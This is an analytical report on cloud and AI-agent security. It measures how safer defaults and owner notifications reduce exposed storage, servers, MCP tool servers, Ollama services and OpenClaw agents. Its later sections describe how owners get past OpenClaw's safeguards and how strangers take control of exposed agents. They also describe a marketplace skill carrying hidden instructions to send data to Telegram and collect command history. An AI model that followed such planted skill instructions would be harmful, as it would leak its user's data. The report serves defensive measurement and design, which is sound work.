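In both columns, the default cuts the rate among new agents by four-fifths. With slow replacement, though, a survey after one year would show the overall rate falling only from 5% to 4.6%, a drop that changes in the sample could easily hide. The rate would take more than six and a half years to get halfway to its final level, compared with about nine months with fast replacement.

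Growth reduces the share of old agents much as replacement does. If the number of agents doubles in a year and nobody removes any, the old ones make up half of the total, as they would if owners had replaced half of a fixed number.

The formula also explains why adoption levels off. The open share never falls below n, because some owners reverse the default on new items. Block coverage in S3 will settle at the share of new buckets whose owners leave the block on. A plateau at around 80% would mean either that owners turn the block off on about a fifth of new buckets, or that some old buckets almost never get replaced. The formula is optimistic in assuming that every item is equally likely to be replaced, because an old bucket that nobody remembers is less likely to be deleted than an average one and more likely to be open by accident.

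The servers give a rough check on replacement rates. In September 2024, enforcement was 32% overall, 42% among the newest servers and 10% among those more than a year old. If no age group exceeded 42%, at most 31% of servers were more than a year old, because a larger share would have pulled the total below 32%. Most servers were therefore less than a year old, which is much closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

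A forecast for agents should use the replacement rate of whatever holds the permission, which may differ from that of the agent itself. The furniture shop might replace its agent with a new version every month but give each version the same service identity, which an engineer created three years ago. A safer default for new identities would never reach that identity. Similarly, Azure's change applies only to new storage accounts, so a container created today in an old account doesn't get the block.

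Companies seem to replace credentials slowly. According to Datadog, the share of AWS users whose access key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud's service accounts it rose from about 17% to 29%, but on Microsoft's cloud it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

AI services are growing quickly enough to offset some of this. The same survey found that 21% of AWS organisations used cloud-hosted AI models in September 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. If the sample was comparable in both years, at least 38% of those organisations (8 of the 21 points) had started within the previous twelve months. A safer default introduced in September 2025 would have covered their first setup. The same default would do far less if introduced in 2030, when most companies will presumably have agents and identities they set up years earlier.

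A provider can avoid the wait by applying the new default to existing items too. In the example, doing this for all 1,000 agents would immediately reduce the number of open ones from 50 to about 10. It would also cut off strangers from agents that are open on purpose, such as a shop's public chat assistant, until their owners reopened them. That is probably why the storage providers did not change existing buckets and accounts.

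### GitHub's token and MongoDB's local binding

In February 2023, GitHub made workflow tokens read-only by default for new organisations. This could be a better natural experiment than any of the storage changes, because organisations created in January 2023 started with a token that could write, those created in March started with a read-only token, and the two groups should otherwise differ little. Comparing how many workflows in each group can write to their repository today would show how many developers keep the safer default and how many reverse it when a workflow fails.

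The published rates of over-privileged workflows can't replace that comparison. Repeating the 2021 count could give 99.8% again even after a large improvement, because its method checked only for the permissions field. The 2026 rate from Moazen and colleagues wouldn't show the change either, because it depends on what a job's steps do, not on the default.

MongoDB, a widely used database program, now has a different kind of default, called local binding. It accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes the setting. A developer who installs it on a laptop and forgets about it no longer exposes a database to the whole network. But many companies run the database and the application on separate machines, so their engineers have to change the setting before the application can connect. An engineer in a hurry may open the database to every address instead of just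 the application's. Local binding should therefore protect forgotten test databases more often than working ones, so a fall in the number of open databases could overstate the fall in exposed customer records.

To measure the effect, one would compare how many installations are open for versions released shortly before and after the change. The number of open databases alone isn't enough, because owners who never update are also less likely to set a password, and the number of installations changes from year to year. Companies have also moved databases to hosted services, so there are fewer that anyone could leave open in this way.

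The same reasoning applies to MCP servers. A default that accepts only local connections causes no inconvenience when the agent runs on the same device as the server. A company that wants many agents to share one server has to remove that protection, and then needs a login in its place.

### The evidence ranked

The changes below are ranked by how well the evidence shows that they reduced exposure. A change can rank low because it did little or because nobody measured it well. Azure comes first because Datadog measured open containers before and after the change. The server defaults come second because enforcing version 2 makes credentials harder to steal, but nobody has counted the thefts it prevented. The comparison by age is still more convincing than any evidence available for storage.

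| Rank | Change | What it covered | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Azure blocks public access, November 2023 | New storage accounts | Public containers fell from 5% to 2.6%, then 1.3% | Moderate. Only one reading from before the change, and growth or better habits could explain part of the fall |
| 2 | Safer server credentials (IMDSv2), from late 2022 | New servers from some images and routes, or in accounts that opt in | 42% enforcement on new servers, 10% on those over a year old | Moderate for the setting, indirect for exposure. Owners of new and old servers also differ |
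| 3 | S3 block on by default, April 2023 | New buckets | Coverage rose from 73% to 79%, public buckets stayed near 1.5% | Weak. No matching figure from before the change, and one year is short if buckets last |
| 4 | S3 block as an option, November 2018 | Buckets and accounts whose owners turned it on | Dangerous permissions were more common in 2020 | Very weak. The claimed fall from 16 million to 1,895 compares files with buckets |
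| Not ranked | GitHub's read-only token, February 2023 | New organisations | Depends on a comparison of organisations created just before and just after the change | The cut-off date would allow a strong test |
| Not ranked | MongoDB's local binding | New installations that keep the setting | Depends on a comparison of open installations by version | Moves to hosted databases would complicate a test |

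## What warnings and notices to owners achieved

Instead of changing a default setting, a provider can nudge the owner with a label, warning, notice or prompt, which steers the choice without removing it. In controlled experiments, notices sent by email or post raised the share of owners who fixed a problem by between 2 and 47 percentage points. There are hardly any comparable measurements for labels and prompts, although a prompt is probably the easiest nudge for an agent platform to add.

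### Amazon's emails and its orange label

Amazon was already emailing the owners of open buckets when Rapid7 published its count in March 2013. The security research firm Securosis, which kept a public bucket for a training course, reprinted one of these emails. In it, Amazon listed the open buckets and explained how to close them. It advised against letting strangers list files, but accepted that some owners had good reasons to allow it. Amazon also said it periodically notified every customer with such a bucket.

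Rapid7's 15.8% doesn't support Securosis's conclusion that one in six S3 users "can't read, or don't care". Owners who acted on the email had closed their buckets before the scan, and some of the others wanted theirs open. One reader of the post suggested many owners worked outside IT departments and used tools that made buckets public without telling them. Such people might not have understood the email.

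In November 2017 Amazon began marking public buckets with an orange label in its console (Fleishman, 2018, *Amazon Announces a Security Change That May Help Companies Using AWS*). Owners didn't have to read an email to see the label, but an engineer who manages buckets through scripts may never see it. The label may have contributed to the temporary dip in dangerous permissions that Cable and colleagues found for 2017 and 2018, but Amazon's other measures at the time may have contributed too.

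Amazon's notices could also be slow. Amazon took four months to warn Cable and colleagues about their decoy buckets, which strangers had found within a day. Google and Alibaba sent no warning during the study about the decoys on their services.

### Warnings that strangers left in buckets

Some strangers warn owners by leaving a text file in a bucket that anyone can write to. Cable and colleagues found 7,475 of these warnings in 4,769 public buckets. More than half dated from just five days in a ten-year period, so most of them probably came from a few bulk scans.

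In 46% of the buckets, the owner was still uploading files between a week and eight years after the intrusion. Cable and colleagues infer that these owners hadn't noticed it. That is likely in most cases, but a program that saves a log every night would keep uploading even if the owner had noticed. Some owners of the other 54% had presumably abandoned their buckets, so they may not have noticed either.

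Cable and colleagues scanned the public buckets again a month after first finding them. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to have become private or disappeared as other public buckets last updated that year. Buckets that received one in 2019 or earlier were up to 7 times less likely to have done so than buckets without a warning. They concluded that warnings help only in the short term.

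The second result has survivorship bias, as did the trend in dangerous permissions. Owners who reacted to an old warning had already closed their buckets and left the sample. Suppose 400 of 1,000 owners are attentive and 600 are not. Attentive owners have a 5% chance of closing their bucket each month without a warning and a 50% chance after one. Inattentive owners have a 1% chance either way.

| | 1,000 warned buckets | 1,000 unwarned buckets |
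|---|---|---|
| Closed in the first month | 206 | 26 |
| Closed in the first year | 468 | 252 |
| Still open after a year | 532 | 748 |
| Chance that one still open closes in the next month | 1.0% | 2.2% |

In this example, the warnings nearly double the number of buckets closed in a year. But someone who first looked after that year would find that the warned buckets still open were only half as likely to close as the unwarned ones. The result for older warnings is therefore consistent with the warnings having worked well.

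The 1.3 figure could be too low because some owners warned early in 2020 would have closed their buckets before the first scan. It could also be too high because the warned buckets had all let strangers write to them, which gives an owner more reason to act, while many of the others only let strangers list files.

Cable and colleagues also reported ten buckets with sensitive contents privately, mostly to the owners. They got six replies, and five of the buckets were still public when they wrote the paper. One company said it knew about the problem, but it left the bucket open. Another stopped strangers from listing its files but not from opening them. A third closed its bucket and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere.

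### Controlled experiments with notices

Some owners fix problems without being told, so researchers need a control group to measure the effect of a notice. They typically find thousands of systems with the same fault, notify some of the owners, and scan all the systems again over the following weeks.

*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reports the notification experiment closest to the case of open buckets. It covered about 9,700 websites whose owners had left a code repository in a public folder, where strangers could copy the source code and any passwords in it. After six weeks, 24.1% of the repositories in the notified groups were no longer exposed, compared with 13.0% in the control group. The notices made little difference for a second set of websites, which ran an outdated version of the publishing program WordPress.

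*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) found the largest effect, in a study of 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a privacy setting that German authorities consider compulsory. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (*Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, 2024) tested up to three notices about malicious files that attackers had placed on other people's websites.

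| Experiment | Problem | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maass and colleagues | Missing privacy setting | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47 |
| *Clickbait PDF Campaigns* | Malicious files on websites | 29.6% | 6.1% | 24 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Code repositories in public folders | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Outdated WordPress | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2 |

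Much of the variation comes from how many owners the notice reached. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, that divided nearly 44,000 WordPress sites into five equal groups. One was a control group, and each of the others got notices through a different channel. Across the whole study, which also included 925 sites with another flaw, only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports reached anyone. About 40% of owners who read a report fixed the problem.

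Notices about the WordPress sites worked best when sent to the contact address in the public register of domain names. The *Errata Slip* by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues reports a gain over the control group of 13.8% for these addresses and 7.7% for general addresses such as "info@". These are probably relative increases, not percentage points. Owners in the best group fixed 280 sites after opening the report, or about 3% of the group, which fits a gain of roughly three points.

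Maass and colleagues avoided most of the delivery problem. German law requires nearly every website to publish contact details, and three researchers independently copied them from each site. Only 3.5% of the emails and 5.8% of the letters came back. The researchers had also chosen a fault that was easy to fix and that nobody had a reason to keep, whereas an owner who has opened a bucket to make an application work has a reason to leave it open.

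A cloud provider has a contact address for each customer, so it should reach more owners than outside researchers do. But that address may belong to whoever pays the bill rather than to the engineer who changed the setting.

### Wording, channel and reminders

Maass and colleagues varied the wording, sender and channel at random. Five weeks after the first notice, and before any reminder, 30% of owners had fixed the problem if the message described it as harmful to visitors' privacy, 43% if it mentioned the law, and 50% if it also mentioned fines. Letters worked better than emails, at 44% against 34%. A letter mentioning fines from a university law group worked best, at 61%. An email about privacy from computer scientists worked worst, at 18%, which was still above the control group's 7%.

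Small changes to an email mattered less. In the 2018 experiment, Stock and colleagues found that a digital signature didn't help. A friendly first message without technical details did worst on the code repositories, at 20.4%, while plain emails with a link to a report reached 25.8%. Only 9% to 13% of owners opened the report, but at least 72% of those who opened it fixed the problem. These owners may have been more conscientious than the rest, so the rate might be lower if everyone read the report.

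The evidence on reminders is mixed. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016) notified network operators about three kinds of fault, including industrial equipment that anyone could reach online. Detailed messages sent straight to the operators worked best. In the best case, about 18% of contacts fixed at least one system within two weeks, about 11 percentage points more than without a notice. Repeat notices had no further effect, and many operators who acted fixed only some of their systems. In the 2018 experiment, a first reminder increased the number of repositories fixed but a second didn't. One reminder therefore seems worth sending, but probably not a long series.

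A fix can also be incomplete or temporary. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), researchers notified the owners of websites whose public code contained working passwords or keys. The number of exposed keys fell from 1,405 to 706 in two weeks. There was no control group, but in the past only about 10% of exposed keys had disappeared in the first month, so the notices almost certainly caused most of the fall. After 172 days the number had risen to 1,019, probably because owners had accidentally published keys again.

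Owners cancelled keys less often than they removed them. The number of working keys fell by only 26% in the first two weeks, and anyone who had copied a key that still worked could go on using it. By contrast, about 95% of the websites that met the privacy rule at the end of Maass and colleagues' study still met it seven months later. That fix was a single setting, which new versions of a site would usually keep.

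*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (Vallet and Monnier, 2026) found no clear benefit from notifying owners. After eight months, 52% of serious problems had gone at French shipping companies and ports that received a private report, and 54% at those that did not. Three cloud buckets were still listable despite a report. However, the groups had only 44 and 35 problems and were not randomly assigned. Even if each problem were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 11 points.

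*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports that three notification campaigns led to repairs of 98% of vulnerable domains and 54% of vulnerable name servers. The researchers worked through national security teams and let each team compare its progress with others'. The campaigns had no control group, so we can't tell how many of those repairs would have happened without the notices.

Providers can go further and cut off a faulty system until its owner repairs it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this kind of quarantine as a response to the disappointing results of ordinary notices. An agent platform could likewise suspend an open agent until its owner confirmed that strangers were meant to use it, though this would force owners to respond instead of just nudging them.

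### Prompts that interrupt an upload

GitHub's push protection, the best-known prompt of this kind, stops a developer from uploading code that contains a recognisable password or key. To continue, the developer must either remove the secret or judge it safe and bypass the block. This forced choice makes push protection a stronger nudge than a label.

GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) reports that push protection prevented 17,000 potential leaks in about its first year, when only paying customers could use it. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that the feature would be on by default for uploads to all public repositories. GitHub later said that this default had blocked millions of secrets, but that the company had also found 39 million leaked secrets in 2024.

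These totals don't give a success rate. The 39 million may include secrets in private repositories, kinds of secret that the block doesn't recognise, and secrets that developers pushed by bypassing it. Also, not every blocked secret would have caused harm. The most useful figure would be the share of prompts after which the developer removed the secret. GitHub already collects the data needed to calculate this, since its *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes counts of blocked and bypassed secrets that each organisation can see for itself.

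False alarms limit how often a platform can interrupt people. In *Keys on Doormats*, a widely used scanner flagged about 2 million possible keys, of which 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Some of the rest were real keys that their owners had already cancelled. The share that worked was 85% for keys to the messaging service Telegram, which have a distinctive format, and below 0.1% for GitHub keys. GitHub blocks only highly identifiable secrets, presumably for this reason. Even so, *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites a survey at one company in which developers bypassed such warnings.

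| Type of nudge | When the owner sees it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | Days to months after the mistake | 2 to 47 points more owners fix the problem |
| Label in view | The next time the owner opens the console | None isolated. Amazon's coincided with a temporary dip |
| Interruption | Before the data is exposed | Millions of blocked secrets, but no rate |

The experiments therefore can't show that interruptions work better than notices, although there are good reasons to expect it. An interruption always reaches the person who is making the choice, and it comes before any exposure. Suppose a notice arrives after 120 days, as Amazon's did for the decoys, and makes an extra 11% of owners close their buckets at once. If the buckets would otherwise have stayed open all year, the notice prevents

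0.11 × (365 − 120) / 365 ≈ 7%

of that year's exposure. A prompt that stopped the same 11% of owners would prevent the full 11%. The practical difference could be larger, because strangers may copy the data in the first few days.

### The screen where someone connects an agent

When the engineer at the furniture shop connects the agent to the database, the platform can show a warning on the screen. It doesn't need to find an address or get past a spam filter, which removes the most common reason notices fail. But the engineer wants the agent to work and has a motive to click through the warning, so a gain of 47 points would be surprising.

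The results on wording suggest that warnings should name a concrete consequence. "This agent can read payroll and 28 other tables" would probably work better than "This agent requests database access". The platform should calculate this list from the actual permissions, because people often misjudge what a credential can do. *Keys on Doormats* describes a developer who said a leaked GitHub token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it gave full access.

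The screen should also make it easy to grant narrower access, for example with a button that covers only the parcel table. Otherwise some people may respond to a warning by giving up the feature. In Maass and colleagues' experiment, 36% of the notified owners who complied did so by removing Google Analytics altogether.

If agents resemble the serverless applications on GitHub, a warning about any unneeded permission would interrupt nearly half of all set-ups, and people would soon learn to dismiss it. A warning shown only for access to all data of a given kind would appear in about one in six set-ups, going by Datadog's figure for AWS servers.

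A prompt at set-up can't warn about a salary file that a colleague saves in the agent's folder three months later, so the platform must send a notice once the file is there. Such a notice can reasonably be expected to bring a gain of around 10 points. It should go to both the person who granted the access and an administrator, with a single reminder. If the owner then disconnects the agent, the platform should also cancel the agent's credential.

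A platform could measure the effect of a prompt directly by showing it to a random half of the people who connect an agent, then counting how many agents in each half have too much access a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

agents, which a large platform could probably collect within days.

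## Agents and tool servers that anyone can reach

Researchers who tested MCP servers on the internet found that about a quarter to two-fifths let strangers use their tools without a login. Many of these are probably harmless test servers. The figures for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, are much less certain. Two counts of OpenClaw agents on the internet, taken a week apart in March 2026, differ about eightfold, and neither shows how many of them a stranger could use.

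### Tests of running servers

Zhou and colleagues published the largest test in May 2026. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each the message that opens an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a login, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) asked for a fixed token or key.

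Duplicate servers make the 40.55% less certain. The researchers removed duplicates only by address and port, so a server that a company runs at several addresses is counted several times. When they later sorted through 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they set aside 387 as duplicates and another 32 that needed no login after all. The true open share is above 40.55% if servers without a login are repeated less often than the others, and below it if they are repeated more often.

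Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations. The team found real sensitive data on only one, the internal customer-records server that anyone could query. The paper doesn't say how many servers the team sampled, so we can't calculate a rate from this case.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found a smaller share of open servers in July 2026. Padilla drew candidate servers from eleven sources, including MCP registries, code-hosting sites and certificate records. In the largest of four scans, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone use tools without a credential. The paper's headline figure is the 91.8% of 414 tested servers that lacked OAuth, but many of those required a key or token instead.

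Padilla's method also raises both percentages, because it counted only servers that completed the opening exchange. This excluded any server that required a login from the first message and so answered with an authentication error.

Three days after the largest scan, 193 of the 464 servers it had confirmed (41.6%) no longer answered. Padilla concludes that developers put servers up and take them down quickly. Some servers probably did disappear, but the scanner also seems to have reached more servers on some days than on others. In the three days before the largest scan, the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464, while the number of candidates rose by only 13%. If turnover is even half as fast as it looks, a safer default for new servers could change the overall rate within weeks.

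### A census of published code

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied published source code rather than running servers. The official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A program searched this code for patterns that suggest a security problem. It flagged 1,373 servers (9.57%) for exposure without authentication, mostly because their code contained lines that accept connections from any network, let any website call the server, or turn authentication off.

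Kraishan then read 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 of them real. Precision, the share of findings that prove real on inspection, was therefore

30 / 42 ≈ 0.71

Multiplying the flagged share by the unrounded precision removes the expected false alarms:

9.57% × 0.714 ≈ 6.83%

That is about 980 servers instead of 1,373. Kraishan checked only 42 findings, so the true precision could plausibly be between 0.56 and 0.83, which gives a range of 5.4% to 7.9%.

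The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the exposures that the program missed. Kraishan looked for these in 120 files without a finding and discovered two problems, neither of them an exposure. But each repository had 19 files on average. If the program missed an exposure in 1% of unflagged files, a check of 120 files would still find none about 30% of the time:

0.99^120 ≈ 0.30

At 19 files per repository, up to 17% of the repositories that looked clean could then contain a missed exposure. Misses probably cluster in certain repositories, which would lower that share. Even so, the 6.83% is better read as a minimum, as Kraishan advises, than as a best estimate.

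### Why the two studies differ sixfold

Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% is nearly six times Kraishan's 6.83%. One reason is that the registry includes many servers that people install on their own devices, where strangers can't reach them. Kraishan's denominator includes these servers, but a scan of the internet wouldn't find them.

This can't explain the whole gap. Even before correcting for false alarms, 12.3% of registry servers that list a remote address and use MCP's current network connection had a high-severity finding of any kind, far below 40.55%.

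The difference between a server's code and its behaviour may explain a larger part of the gap. If a developer never thought about a login, the code may contain no line that the program would flag as a mistake. Some hosting services also give every program they host a public address and leave the login to the developer, so a server can be open even if nothing in its code mentions networks. Other servers are flagged but closed to the public, because a company runs them behind its own login. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by contacting the servers.

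The registry also counts each program once, while a scan counts every running copy. If 500 people run the same example server without a login, they add 500 open servers to the scan but only one to the registry count. Device search engines may also recognise an open server more easily than one that requires a login, because the open server returns more information to a stranger. Scans of storage buckets were similarly biased towards public ones.

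If someone will check the forecast with an outside scan, the right comparison is the tests of running servers, which suggest 23% to 41%. Kraishan's figure instead measures how often a published server comes with settings that would expose it.

### Public language-model services

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 public services running language models on 20 April 2025, built on 15 software packages. Anyone could reach these services, but many would have rejected a stranger's requests. To learn how many would respond, the researchers sent requests without a login to a sample of services for each of 13 packages.

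| Package | Services found | Share of sample that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 80% |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 16% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 14% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 11% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 0.3% |

Weighting each of the 13 rates by the number of services gives an overall rate of 43%, or about 133,000 services that would respond to anyone. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, accounts for 94% of those services. The rate across the other packages is about 5%. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about a new service from the overall rate without knowing which software it uses.

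There are fewer owners than services. For example, 6,206 services shared one domain name and two internet addresses. Most of the 133,000 shouldn't count as data leaks. A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can usually list its models and often use them at the owner's expense, but the server may not have access to any company files.

### Tracing the OpenClaw figures

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computer or server and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands and use the email and other accounts that its owner connects. Its developer released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and finally OpenClaw in the last week of January 2026, as it was becoming very popular.

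Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, report that about 500,000 OpenClaw instances were internet-facing in late March 2026, and that more than 30,000 exposed instances had "material security risks" in the same period. The two figures come from different scans made weeks apart, so dividing one by the other, which gives 6%, doesn't reliably measure the share of exposed agents that were risky.

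VentureBeat published both numbers in one table, with their sources. The 500,000 comes from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who searched Censys during an interview on 24 March. He said the count was almost half a million, up from 230,000 a week earlier and about 6,300 in the agent's first week. The article doesn't include the search terms.

The 30,000 is the number of distinct instances that the security ratings company Bitsight found in daily scans between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Bitsight counted every instance it found, whether or not it looked risky, including those that required a password.

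Other counts from the same months vary just as much. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances at the end of January, found by searching for the two earlier names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company SecurityScorecard counted more than 40,000. Constantinescu (2026) later put that count at more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The latest count is in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

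| Date in 2026 | Data from | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with either earlier name |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances over 13 days on the usual port |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
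| 24 March | Censys, searched by Maor | Almost 500,000 | Unpublished search |
| 31 March | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances on four ports that had just answered a scan |

Constantinescu describes the figure of 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. People can't have installed that many agents in a day, so SecurityScorecard's scan was probably still adding results.

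Both March figures come from Censys data. Different search terms are a much more likely explanation for the gap than a real fall from 500,000 to 63,070, which would mean that 87% of the agents disappeared in a week. The search by CyberDesserts missed agents on ordinary web ports, where *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, by the security company Hunt.io, found many. Maor's search may have included outdated entries or counted one agent under several names. The 63,070 figure is better documented but probably too low.

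CyberDesserts argues that exposure fell by 53% after the February warnings, from 135,000 to 63,070, but the two counts come from different companies' scans. Limited coverage probably doesn't explain Censys' lower count, since Durumeric (2025) estimates that Censys finds 33% to 170% more live services than other popular scan engines. However, the two companies may define an instance differently, and definitions alone seem to have produced an eightfold gap within the Censys data. The counts from Maor's three lookups, which are the closest to a repeated search, rose each time. There seems to be no count after March, so the number today could be very different.

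These figures also include agents that strangers can reach but that would not accept their commands. According to Censys, most of the 21,639 instances it saw in January still required a token, so fewer than about 10,800 were open, and perhaps far fewer.

The total number of OpenClaw agents is even harder to establish. Li and colleagues cite more than 3 million monthly users by late April. If each user ran one agent, the two March counts would mean that 2% or 17% of agents were on the public internet. Fewer than half of those would be open if the January pattern still held.

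An agent that anyone can reach can do a lot of damage. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January. The researcher could use them to read credentials for the owners' connected applications, give the agents orders and take full control of the software container the agents ran in. Strangers also find agents faster than they find buckets. Cruz quotes the operators of an OpenClaw decoy, who saw the first probes within minutes. A scanner can try every ordinary internet address for one service in a few hours, without having to guess names as it would for buckets.

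### From a private machine to a public one

MCP servers, Ollama and OpenClaw often become open to anyone in the same way. The software starts out on a developer's own computer and accepts connections only from that machine. A login seems unnecessary there, so it has none or an optional one. Later somebody moves it to a rented server to reach it from a phone or share it with colleagues, but they can't connect because it still accepts only local connections. The documentation describes a setting that accepts connections from any address. Once the owner changes it, colleagues can connect, but so can strangers.

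In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue that such exposure is a predictable result of software designed for a trusted network that the owner has to provide. They note that Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network. Ray, a system for spreading computing work over many machines, has a control page with no login by design, and according to its documentation, a firewall is supposed to keep strangers out.

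OpenClaw has more safeguards, but Cruz describes how owners get past them. An owner who wants access from anywhere chooses the setup option that listens on all networks. The browser then refuses to connect securely, and the error message names a setting that turns the check off. OpenClaw then asks for a password or token, but it accepts a single letter. Other owners put a second program in front of the agent to pass on requests from the internet. OpenClaw treats these requests as local, which can leave it with no login.

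*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of exposed instances ran on cloud or hosting services. That would be consistent with owners having moved them there, but a scan would seldom find agents on people's laptops anyway, because home routers block most incoming connections. Users have also reported the problem. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and found that access-control failures were among the most common weaknesses. One user reported that the control page was exposed, credentials were unencrypted, and the sandbox that limits what the agent can do was disabled.

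### A written rule and a built-in login

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, didn't require a login for remote servers. According to Zhou and colleagues, the March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for logins over HTTP, the protocol that remote servers use. Padilla, however, says the specification treats OAuth as optional. The two descriptions are compatible because the rule applies only to servers that have a login, so a server without one can still comply with the specification.

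So the 40.55% is weak evidence that developers ignore written requirements. Servers with a login are a better test. Of the 4,740 such servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 51% used OAuth, the required method, more than a year after the revision, and the rest used fixed tokens or keys. The team tested 119 OAuth servers in full and found at least one security flaw in every one. These servers may not be typical, since the team chose ones that let new programs register automatically and that it could log in to.

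Nobody seems to have measured the share of servers that were open before March 2025, so the rule may have helped a little. In Kraishan's census, 44.2% of the servers that listed MCP's older network connection had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those that listed the current one. This may be because newer software has safer defaults. Kraishan's view that the older connection is a sign of old, poorly maintained code would explain the difference equally well.

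There is stronger evidence that a product's default settings matter. Open WebUI gives users a web page for talking to a model, and people commonly install it alongside Ollama. About 80% of the Ollama services that Hou and colleagues sampled answered requests without a login, but only 0.5% of the Open WebUI services did. Owners' carefulness is unlikely to explain a gap of about 150 times. The true difference in security may be somewhat smaller, because Hou and colleagues sent different requests to each package, and some services may show outsiders only a web page.

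OpenClaw's developers made a login compulsory at the end of January 2026, when the first release under that name removed the option to run without authentication. This is stronger than a default setting because an owner can't simply switch back. Its effect on the number of open agents is unknown, because the scans counted agents that strangers could reach, whether or not they required a login.

At first the change can't have affected many of the exposed agents because, as with virtual servers, the safer version protected only those who installed it. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* reports that only 8.8% of instances had the OpenClaw name. Another 68.9% were still called Clawdbot and 22.3% Moltbot, and their owners could have left authentication off. Cruz found that the number of Moltbot instances was still growing after the project had replaced that version.

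In September 2026, Kraishan was still recommending safer defaults for MCP server frameworks. With these defaults, a new server would accept only local connections, refuse calls from unknown websites and require a login unless the developer explicitly turned it off. If a framework adopted them, researchers could compare its versions, as with MongoDB. But they would need to test running servers to see whether the login stays on once a developer allows remote access.

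## Agents and assistants that hold more access than they need

Outsiders can't tell whether an agent has too much access, and only the user sees what a workplace assistant answers. The evidence on both comes from published code, surveys, data that security companies collect from their customers, and experiments. The firmest numbers are from published code, where somewhere between 4% and 10% of add-ons for agents do more than the user's task needs, and about 6% of coding-agent setups approve broad commands in advance. Neither figure is a rate for agents that companies have deployed, and there is no comparable figure for assistants.

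### Skills that do more than the user asked

A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular job. People download skills from public marketplaces. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 of these skills and found that 6,590, or 9.6%, took at least one action beyond what the user's request called for.

One of these skills, "deep-work", logs the user's hours of concentrated work and draws a chart. To show last week's chart, an agent only needs to read the log. The skill also contains instructions to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

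Wu and colleagues counted an action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or the agent could finish the task without it. Their program lists a skill's actions, picks out any that don't fit the skill's stated purpose, and writes user requests that should trigger them. It then runs each request with and without the suspect action, and a language model judges whether the result still meets the request. This standard is stricter than the written-purpose test because it applies to one task at a time. But it covers only what a skill does, not everything its permissions would allow. That probably explains why the 9.6% figure is so far below the 47.7% of serverless applications with unneeded permissions.

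The team's two accuracy checks point to different rates. In the first, the program examined 200 skills that people had labelled by hand. It caught 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 clean ones. A false-alarm rate of 6% matters a lot in a marketplace where most skills are clean. If p is the true share of bad skills, then

0.95p + 0.06(1 − p) = 0.0965, so p ≈ 4%

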